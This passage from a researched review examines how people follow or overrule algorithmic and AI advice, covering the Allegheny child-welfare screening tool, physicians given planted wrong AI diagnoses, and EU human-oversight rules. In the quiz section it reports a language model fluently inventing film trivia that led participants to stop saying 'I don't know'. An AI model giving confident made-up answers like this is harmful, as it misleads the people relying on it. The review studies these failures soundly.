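The best evidence that staff were looking at the tool is the rise from 58% to 71% when it arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no other change at the time that would explain the rise. But if the label caused it, staff should have screened in fewer of the families that qualified for the label but had it hidden by the glitch, and apparently they did not. There may have been too few families with badly wrong scores to reveal a difference. Or the tool may have made staff look harder at every family's history, regardless of the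 score.

The study is also retrospective, and nobody randomised which families received wrong scores. The glitch affected families with particular kinds of records, so these families differed from the others in ways that could have influenced staff. Some inputs had also changed by the time of the recalculation for reasons unrelated to the glitch. For example, the records might now name a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation could itself lead to such a change, and staff would then seem to have foreseen a high score that their decision had helped to produce. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have mattered less than the false zeros.

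As with the bail judges, some outcomes are missing, because nobody knows what a visit would have found in the families that staff screened out. Acceptance for services is also a decision by the agency. So the study is good evidence that staff didn't follow the scores blindly, but much weaker evidence about how many children were safer as a result.

### What made it possible to disagree with the screen

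Call workers heard the allegation itself, while the score summarized administrative records. They could also open those records, which still held the correct values. This made the fault unusually easy to work around, because a worker who looked up a family's history would see the earlier cases that the score had left out.

Staff could also disagree with the label. Having to ask a supervisor made this harder, but they still screened out 43% of the families that had the label by mistake. If the label had truly been mandatory, all of those families would have been investigated.

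Experience probably helped too. The staff had learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. They are also unsure whether explaining each score would have helped staff. A list of inputs might have revealed the false zeros, or it might have looked so complete that nobody opened the original records.

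Distrust may also be part of the explanation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny call screeners said they had learned little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They had made a group game of trying to understand it. General distrust makes staff less likely to follow any label, so it cannot by itself explain why they followed right labels more often than wrong ones.

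The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had independent information and room to disagree, but most of them made results worse by overruling. One reason may be that their extra information was less useful. A caller describing what happened to a child gives the worker direct information about what they have to judge, whereas a missing telephone number told the judges little about whether a defendant would return to court. Independent information seems necessary for good overruling, but the person deciding also has to know which parts of it matter.

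Checking a parent's file also does little against faults in a tool's design. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the Allegheny tool marked parents with disabilities as risky, partly through behavioural health data. The file would not expose this problem, because it is consistent with the model.

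### A randomised trial of a similar tool

Unlike the accident in Allegheny, the study in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) was a randomized experiment, but it did not show workers any wrong scores. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers decide together which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw determined whether a team could see a family's score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

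The score again ran from 1 to 20, with no mandatory label, and predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. Its AUC was 0.76, slightly better than Allegheny's 0.72. It summarised the family's history but did not account for the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model did not use.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. Neither result is conclusive. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time for injuries and about 5% of the time for the index.

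The teams achieved this without obviously following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. But the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits than the corresponding children in the control group, which suggests the teams were choosing better. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes somewhat more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what was new.

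In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to fit it. Wildeman and colleagues infer that such tools may have only a modest effect. The trial makes that inference less safe, since a score can apparently improve a decision without pulling it towards the score. An auditor who measured only how closely its decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool did nothing.

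Grimon and Mills also estimated what a mandatory rule would have added. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score were already finding most of the children a mandate would have caught, and the mandate would also have sent investigators to many other families.

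### Race and the effect of overruling

Allegheny's child-welfare staff seem to have narrowed the racial gap their tool would have produced, whereas Kentucky's bail judges widened a racial gap by responding unevenly to a recommendation. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared what the Allegheny staff did with what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone.

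| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The tool alone would also have screened in more children overall (58%, compared with roughly 47%), so the comparison is not quite like-for-like. But the higher overall rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the gap would have been 11.7 points even under a rule that investigated only labelled families, who made up 26% of the children.

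The gap had been 7.8 points in the years before the tool, so little had changed. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) likewise reports that an evaluation commissioned by the county found no large or consistent differences between racial groups, and that part of an early gain in accuracy faded. However, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023), a draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, found that the tool reduced disparities in screening, in opening cases and in removing children from home. Two of its three authors helped to build the tool.

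Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, which looked like evidence that overruling the tool did harm. The county then sent them a corrected dataset and advised them to prepare it differently, and the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

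The tool is still in use. In December 2018, the county replaced the version that had the glitch (Allegheny County, 2019). Its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as supporting professional judgment. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into possible discrimination against people with disabilities (WESA, 2023). The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks*, from the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026).

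### The overseer whom the law imagines

Laws on AI often rely on people like Allegheny's call workers to catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

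These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that sector-specific laws already regulate.

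Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people are unable to do the overseeing the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape blame. He wants agencies to show evidence that their overseers can do the job before they adopt a tool. He later added that overseers have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

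Allegheny's call workers are a counterexample to the claim that people can't do this kind of oversight at all. They were busy and nobody had warned them of the fault, yet they followed wrong labels less often than right ones. But the case does little to support the policies Green criticises. A legislator could not have predicted from the wording of an oversight rule that these workers would overrule fairly well and that most of the mid-Atlantic judges would do it badly. Green's demand for evidence still holds, and this case arguably strengthens it.

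Article 14 covers some of what helped in Allegheny, especially the power to overrule, but it does not require overseers to have any information the system lacks. Without such information, awareness of automation bias could even do harm, because overseers who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones might respond by overruling more of them. That lowers accuracy if the system is usually right.

The evidence Green wants is hard to collect in child welfare. Testing staff with invented calls would be safer than showing them false scores on real ones, but De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that staff would treat an invented call like a real allegation of abuse. An agency can at least store the scores that staff saw and the inputs behind them. If someone later finds a fault, they can work out how often staff followed the wrong scores.

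## Doctors who are given right and wrong AI suggestions

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study wrong scores in Allegheny only because a fault produced them. Researchers who work with doctors can introduce errors deliberately. They take scans or written cases with known answers, attach a wrong suggestion to some of them, and ask doctors for diagnoses that won't be used in patient care. These experiments give fairly direct measurements of both follow rates, *a* for right advice and *b* for wrong advice.

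In some of these experiments, doctors give up sound judgments because an AI suggestion contradicts them, while in others they reject correct answers from a model that is far better at the task than they are.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

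A review of AI in clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion is right, answering correctly means following it, so the first column is *a*. The second column gives only an upper limit on *b*, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one. For the inexperienced radiologists, *b* was at most about 80%, so they may have followed wrong suggestions as often as right ones. For the very experienced radiologists, it was at most 54.5%.

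These figures don't show how much the AI's wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Some radiologists would have chosen the same wrong category without any suggestion, and the 80% is their accuracy with correct suggestions, not their accuracy without AI.

### Radiologists who gained little from good predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although an accurate system should help radiologists a great deal if they follow suggestions this readily. Their performance did improve when they had contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the AI did not have.

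Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes in how radiologists update their beliefs. They give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of what they have already seen. To infer this, one has to compare how people's judgments respond to new information with how they should respond. Bayes' rule supplies the standard:

new odds of disease = old odds × (chance of this AI output if the disease is present ÷ chance of it if the disease is absent)

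Both chances have to be calculated given what the radiologist already knows. Suppose she sees a faint shadow on a chest X-ray and thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. The AI marks 80% of all X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 20% of those from patients without it. If the AI's errors were unrelated to hers, a mark would multiply her odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, raising her probability of pneumonia from 50% to 80%.

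But a shadow also makes the AI more likely to mark an X-ray. Suppose that among X-rays with a shadow like this one, it marks 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without. Then a mark should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which makes pneumonia 60% likely. If the AI leaves the X-ray unmarked, she should multiply her odds by 10 ÷ 40, or one quarter, which makes pneumonia 20% likely.

A radiologist who makes both mistakes starts with the wrong factors, 4 and one quarter, and then weakens them. If she gives the AI half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, which means taking the square root of each factor, she multiplies the odds by 2 when the AI makes a mark and by one half when it doesn't.

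| AI output | Correct probability of pneumonia | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the X-ray | 60% | 67% |
| Leaves it unmarked | 20% | 33% |

She gives the AI too much weight when it agrees with the shadow and too little when it disagrees. The numbers are invented, and with other numbers the two mistakes could cancel out or one could outweigh the other. The example shows how one habit can make a person rely too much on the AI in one case and too little in the next, so that an average over many cases hides both mistakes.

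In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best way for hospitals to divide the work is to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### Right diagnoses that doctors turned down

Radiology AI usually gives its predictions as numbers or marks on an image, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT gives a diagnosis in words and can include reasons for it, which might make its advice easier to use. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and one group could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference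 that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

A later trial had a much better result. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them nephrologists in France. The doctors could list several possible diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if the right one was among the top three. In the group without AI, 37.2% of answers were correct. Doctors in the other group answered, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%.

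Bentegeac and colleagues compare their trial with earlier ones, including a 2026 trial in which Everett and colleagues tried two ways for doctors and an AI to work on a diagnosis together.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

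The trials used different scoring, so scores are mainly comparable within a row. In every row, doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone. The size of the gain from AI help depends partly on what the control group had. Goh's control group could look things up, but the unassisted nephrologists had nothing to consult, which makes any help look better.

The nephrology trial lost accuracy when doctors did not adopt GPT-5's correct diagnoses. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these (48%) and left the other 93 wrong, even though they had seen the right diagnosis. A more accurate model would not fix this under-reliance, because GPT-5 was already right in all 178.

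Doctors who expect an AI to make errors have good reason not to copy its diagnosis. Written cases are also easier for a language model than work on a hospital ward, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts and arranged them around a single diagnosis. Doctors who resist GPT-5's suggestions in written cases may have learned to do so in messier ones, but the 93 answers were still wrong.

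### Right judgments that wrong advice overturned

The nephrologists rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. This happened with only one of the 69 answers that were right at first. But the 69 appear to include answers GPT-5 agreed with, so the rate when GPT-5 was wrong is higher than one in 69, though probably still low.

Pathologists changed right judgments to wrong ones more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen.

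Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. In 38 of the 560 assisted answers, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong when given a wrong AI suggestion. The percentage must be higher among answers that were right beforehand, since there were fewer than 560 of those.

In another 29 answers, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side with the AI. So when experts switched sides to agree with the AI, they were more often wrong than right. Yet their estimates improved overall. Without a time limit, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. This was possible because many estimates moved closer to the truth without switching sides.

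The experts had mostly split the difference between their own first estimate and the AI's, a little in favour of their own. Rosbach and colleagues describe this with a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

A weight *w* of 0 means the expert ignores the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert copies it. The fitted weight on the AI was 0.44. At that weight, an expert who first says 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, past the threshold, without accepting the AI's answer. If the true figure is 20%, the expert would then make the wrong decision, even though most people would call the move a cautious compromise.

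Some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI. A pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later won't give exactly the same number, and if the first number was close to 25%, the second can fall on the other side by chance. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a small Spanish experiment in which 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if its suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time if they were hidden. They agreed even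 when the suggestions were hidden because the doctors and the AI were making the same mistakes independently.

Seeing the wrong suggestion therefore accounted for at most 17 of the 55.8 points, and even that difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). The share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

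A 2025 trial tested whether doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses could still be misled by its errors. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). The resulting report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians given recommendations with planted errors to those given error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model. Sánchez reports that the erroneous advice still misled them. Because every participant had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

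Training may do more to help doctors use good advice than to protect them from bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by the same team, in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without one.

### Doctors who did not learn from their own patients

In nearly all of these experiments, doctors never learn the correct answer, so they cannot discover that the AI is unreliable. Practising doctors do find out, at least sometimes, because they see whether their patients recover. This feedback might correct overreliance.

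In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 people recruited online who said they were physicians. Each treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

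In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 participants, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the drug's effect on the recovery rate, which was 50 points in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

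| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, the average participant withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients with the low label, and six or seven of those patients would have recovered only if treated. Here too, participants' general attitudes towards AI, and how reliable they thought this AI was, did not predict how far they followed the labels.

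The participants' choices also limited what they could learn. Someone who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three untreated ones, far too few to show what happens without the drug. Similarly, bail judges can't see what the defendants they jail would have done if released.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The participants had never heard of the disease, had no other information about the patients, and may have assumed that someone had already tested the classification. The feedback also gave those who started out trusting the labels little reason to doubt them. A typical participant gave the effective drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and in samples that small, chance alone often produces a 14-point difference between the two recovery rates.

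That defence works less well for the useless drug. Each participant saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, with recovery equally common in both groups, and still rated the drug well above zero. In both experiments, the ratings for the high label were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Perhaps many participants judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated patients did. But treated patients with the low label recovered just as often, and participants rated the drug much lower for them, so the label affected what participants believed as well as whom they treated.

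### Whether experience helps

Experienced doctors follow wrong AI advice less often than beginners in most experiments that compare them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's marks. The very experienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 both times.

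*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast among trainees. Twenty radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. For each case, the residents recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check-up a year later.

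| Residents | Correct plan when the AI estimate was right | Correct plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the case was a cancer and the AI estimate was too low, the early residents chose the correct plan only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. The advanced residents could tell which estimates were wrong. Rating their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, they typically gave the right ones a 5 and the wrong ones a 1, while the early residents typically gave them a 4 and a 3.

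The difference between the two columns shows how much a more accurate model would help each group, if the residents kept responding to right and wrong advice as they did here. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy would raise early residents' accuracy by about a third of a point and advanced residents' accuracy by almost nothing. The AI's errors did the advanced residents little harm because they hardly needed its help, at least on these cases.

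Experience can also make people ignore good advice. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in practice moved less towards the AI's estimate. This was an average over right and wrong advice, so it shows that they were more independent, but not necessarily that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because they have already made up their minds. In the nephrology trial, experience made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped, although the trial was too small to rule one out.

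An organisation therefore can't estimate its follow rates just from the average seniority of its staff. Experience seems to lower *b*, but whether it also lowers *a* depends on the task. It apparently didn't lower *a* for the very experienced mammogram readers in Dratsch's experiment.

### A ten-second limit

Hospital work is hurried, and a doctor with no time to check an AI's suggestion might accept it unchecked. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds each for half of the images. The experts relied on the AI more under this limit, and the weight they gave its estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

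Wrong advice overturned 19 right judgments in 280 answers with the time limit and the same number in 280 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The shift in weight is based on many more answers and deserves more confidence.

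A ten-second countdown for each image also doesn't represent the time pressure of a busy day well. Pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of cases still waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. They can then choose which cases to hurry, but a fixed limit per image doesn't let them.

### Explanations that come with the diagnosis

De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether explanations would have helped Allegheny's staff to spot wrong scores. For radiologists, whether explanations help seems to depend on the kind of explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists and gave each 20 real cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of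 five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

Compared with working alone, the step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5 points and the list by 2.5, and either of these could be chance. The formats also differed in how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI:

| Format | Accuracy of the AI's first diagnosis | Share of wrong first diagnoses that radiologists matched |
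|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Radiologists who saw a ranked list of AI diagnoses agreed with a wrong first diagnosis more than twice as often as those who saw only a single answer, even though a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt about the first. Perhaps a ranked list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives carefully.

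Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 made different errors in different formats, with seven wrong first diagnoses in the list format and four in the step-by-step one. If the additional errors were plausible, radiologists would have matched them more often whatever the layout.

The benefit of step-by-step arguments is also hard to separate from the AI's accuracy, because GPT-4 was right more often when it argued step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, the step-by-step group still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, that group had no significant advantage, and the list group scored slightly higher (95.8% against 94.0%). This comparison drops the cases in which the formats differed most, so it may hide a real effect.

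When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists matched it about 30% of the time, whether it came with an argument or as a plain answer, so the explanations did not obviously help them catch errors. It is safer to conclude that the format changes how often doctors follow the AI, and that an organisation redesigning the screen should measure those rates again.

### How often the invented AI is wrong

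Researchers who plant errors need many of them to measure *b*. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 later suggestions (30%) were wrong, and in the study of residents about half were. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often. Sánchez cites the error rate in Dratsch's experiment and its use of a simulated AI as reasons not to generalise from the result.

The AI's error rate matters even if the doctors' habits stay the same. Suppose Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists read 1,000 mammograms with the same accuracies as in the experiment.

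| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong answers despite right advice | Wrong answers after wrong advice | Radiologists' accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | 241 | 62% | 70% |
| 5% | 190 | 40 | 77% | 95% |

At the experiment's error rate, most of the participants' mistakes come after wrong advice, so they seem to trust machines too much. If the system were 95% accurate, the same participants would make nearly five times as many mistakes by rejecting right advice as they would after wrong advice, and they would seem stubborn. How often the AI was wrong could explain much of the apparent conflict between this experiment and the trials in which doctors ignored good models.

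The table keeps the follow rates fixed, but *b* might well be higher when errors are rare. If so, an experiment with many errors can exaggerate the total harm from wrong advice while underestimating how readily doctors would accept each error.

Invented errors may also differ from the errors a real AI makes. The false risk estimates that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed to residents were at least 33 percentage points from the right ones, which an advanced resident can hardly miss. A real system may instead fail on images that humans also find hard, so Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI. But they had trained it on images from only one of their three sources, and it made substantial errors on about half of the study's images, so the error rate was still unrealistic.

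*Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, used eight cases on a website and acknowledges that such a tool can't reproduce the risk of a real decision or the conversations in which doctors discuss a patient. Nobody knows whether doctors would follow the advice more or less often in real practice. Fear of harming someone could make a doctor check the AI more carefully, or follow it more readily because the doctor could cite it afterwards to defend the decision. Kentucky's judges apparently found the legislature's recommendation useful in this way.

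Trials with real patients avoid these problems, and the large ones are encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without raising the share of healthy women given false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out suspicious growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it.

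In both trials the software pointed to something a doctor could look at directly, which is easier to check than a diagnosis in words. But a count of cancers found doesn't show how many correct marks the radiologists dismissed, or how many more cancers they would have found if they had accepted those marks.

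## Quiz-takers who are given confident wrong answers

The experiments with doctors measured how often people answered correctly, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. Outside the laboratory, people can often decline, as when a witness admits that she didn't notice the colour of a car. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five online experiments, 3,132 participants took a short quiz and could decline any question. Some could also get advice from an AI model, and that advice was nearly always wrong.

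### Why the quiz was about films

If an AI's advice is good, it makes sense to follow it and to answer questions one would otherwise leave blank. An experiment with good advice therefore can't distinguish sensible delegation from a habit of deferring to the AI whether its advice is good or bad, so Marcoccia and colleagues needed questions on which delegation would be a bad idea.

They chose six small visual details from films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. People seldom write about such details online, so a language model trained on online text tends to make something up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, did so fluently. For example, it said that Asenath keeps a female capuchin monkey as a companion, but her pet is a cat.

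Participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked the questions to make the model fail. They may have assumed that it was as good at film trivia as other AI systems they had used, which would have made following its advice reasonable. The study shows that people deferred to bad advice, but they may have done so because they overestimated this AI rather than because they stopped thinking.

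### How many people still declined

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers recorded from it earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people who could ask it declined 3%.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third experiment asked everyone how confident they were after each question. The fourth dropped that rating and reminded the paid participants of the payment rule every time. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

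| Experiment | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect was as large when quiz-takers saw the advice without asking for it, which is how many people now see AI answers in search engines and office software.

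The share of questions that people declined without AI varied from 17% to 44%, although the questions and the option to decline were the same. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people to guess. They also counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so some of the "declines" may have come from participants who just wanted to finish. When AI was available, those participants could copy its answer almost as easily as leave a blank. Honest admissions of ignorance may therefore have fallen somewhat less than the table suggests, though there would have to be many such participants to explain a drop from 44% to 3%.

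### Where the extra wrong answers came from

In the unpaid groups of the fourth experiment, people without AI declined about 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. People with AI declined 2, got 10 or 11 right and got 88 wrong. Of the about 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to the drop in declining and 17 to the drop in right answers. Most of the extra wrong answers were on questions that people would otherwise have declined, but some replaced answers they would have got right.

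The scores also suggest how much people copied. Of the 18 recorded answers that participants could see, three for each question, two matched an answer the researchers accepted (a white kit and a green turtle). Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11%, or about 6% if the coders rejected the kit answer because the model had added blue trim. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

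People with AI were more confident even though they got fewer questions right. In the third experiment, without payment, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, but they got only 10% of the questions right. People without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% right, so they were about as confident as they should have been. Part of the difference in confidence could be an artefact, because people presumably feel little confidence in a question they have declined, and those without AI declined more. But even if people without AI had given every declined question a rating of zero, their average for the answered ones would have been only about 36.

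Capraro told IBM Think that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". When people take advice from another person, they usually move only about a third of the way towards it, and the pathologists in the previous section moved a little less than halfway towards the AI's estimate. The comparison is not quite fair to the quiz-takers, because they couldn't choose an answer between a monkey and a cat the way a pathologist can choose an estimate between 20% and 40%. Many of them probably also had no opinion of their own before they saw the advice.

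### What ten cents changed

Under the payment rule, blank answers lost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. Paid participants with AI in the third experiment were right 17% of the time and wrong 81% of the time. By this rule, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for those without AI.

But the paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If they thought they had nearly a three-in-four chance of being right, answering was the correct choice under the payment rule. A penalty for wrong answers gives people a reason to decline when they have doubts, and the AI's answers had apparently removed most of those doubts.

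Payment made people more sceptical of the AI. With payment, they asked for advice on 4.9 questions rather than 5.4 in the third experiment, and on 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the fourth. In the fourth and fifth experiments, payment narrowed the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI by about a third, but barely changed the gap in how often they declined to answer. It is unclear how paid participants improved, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere.

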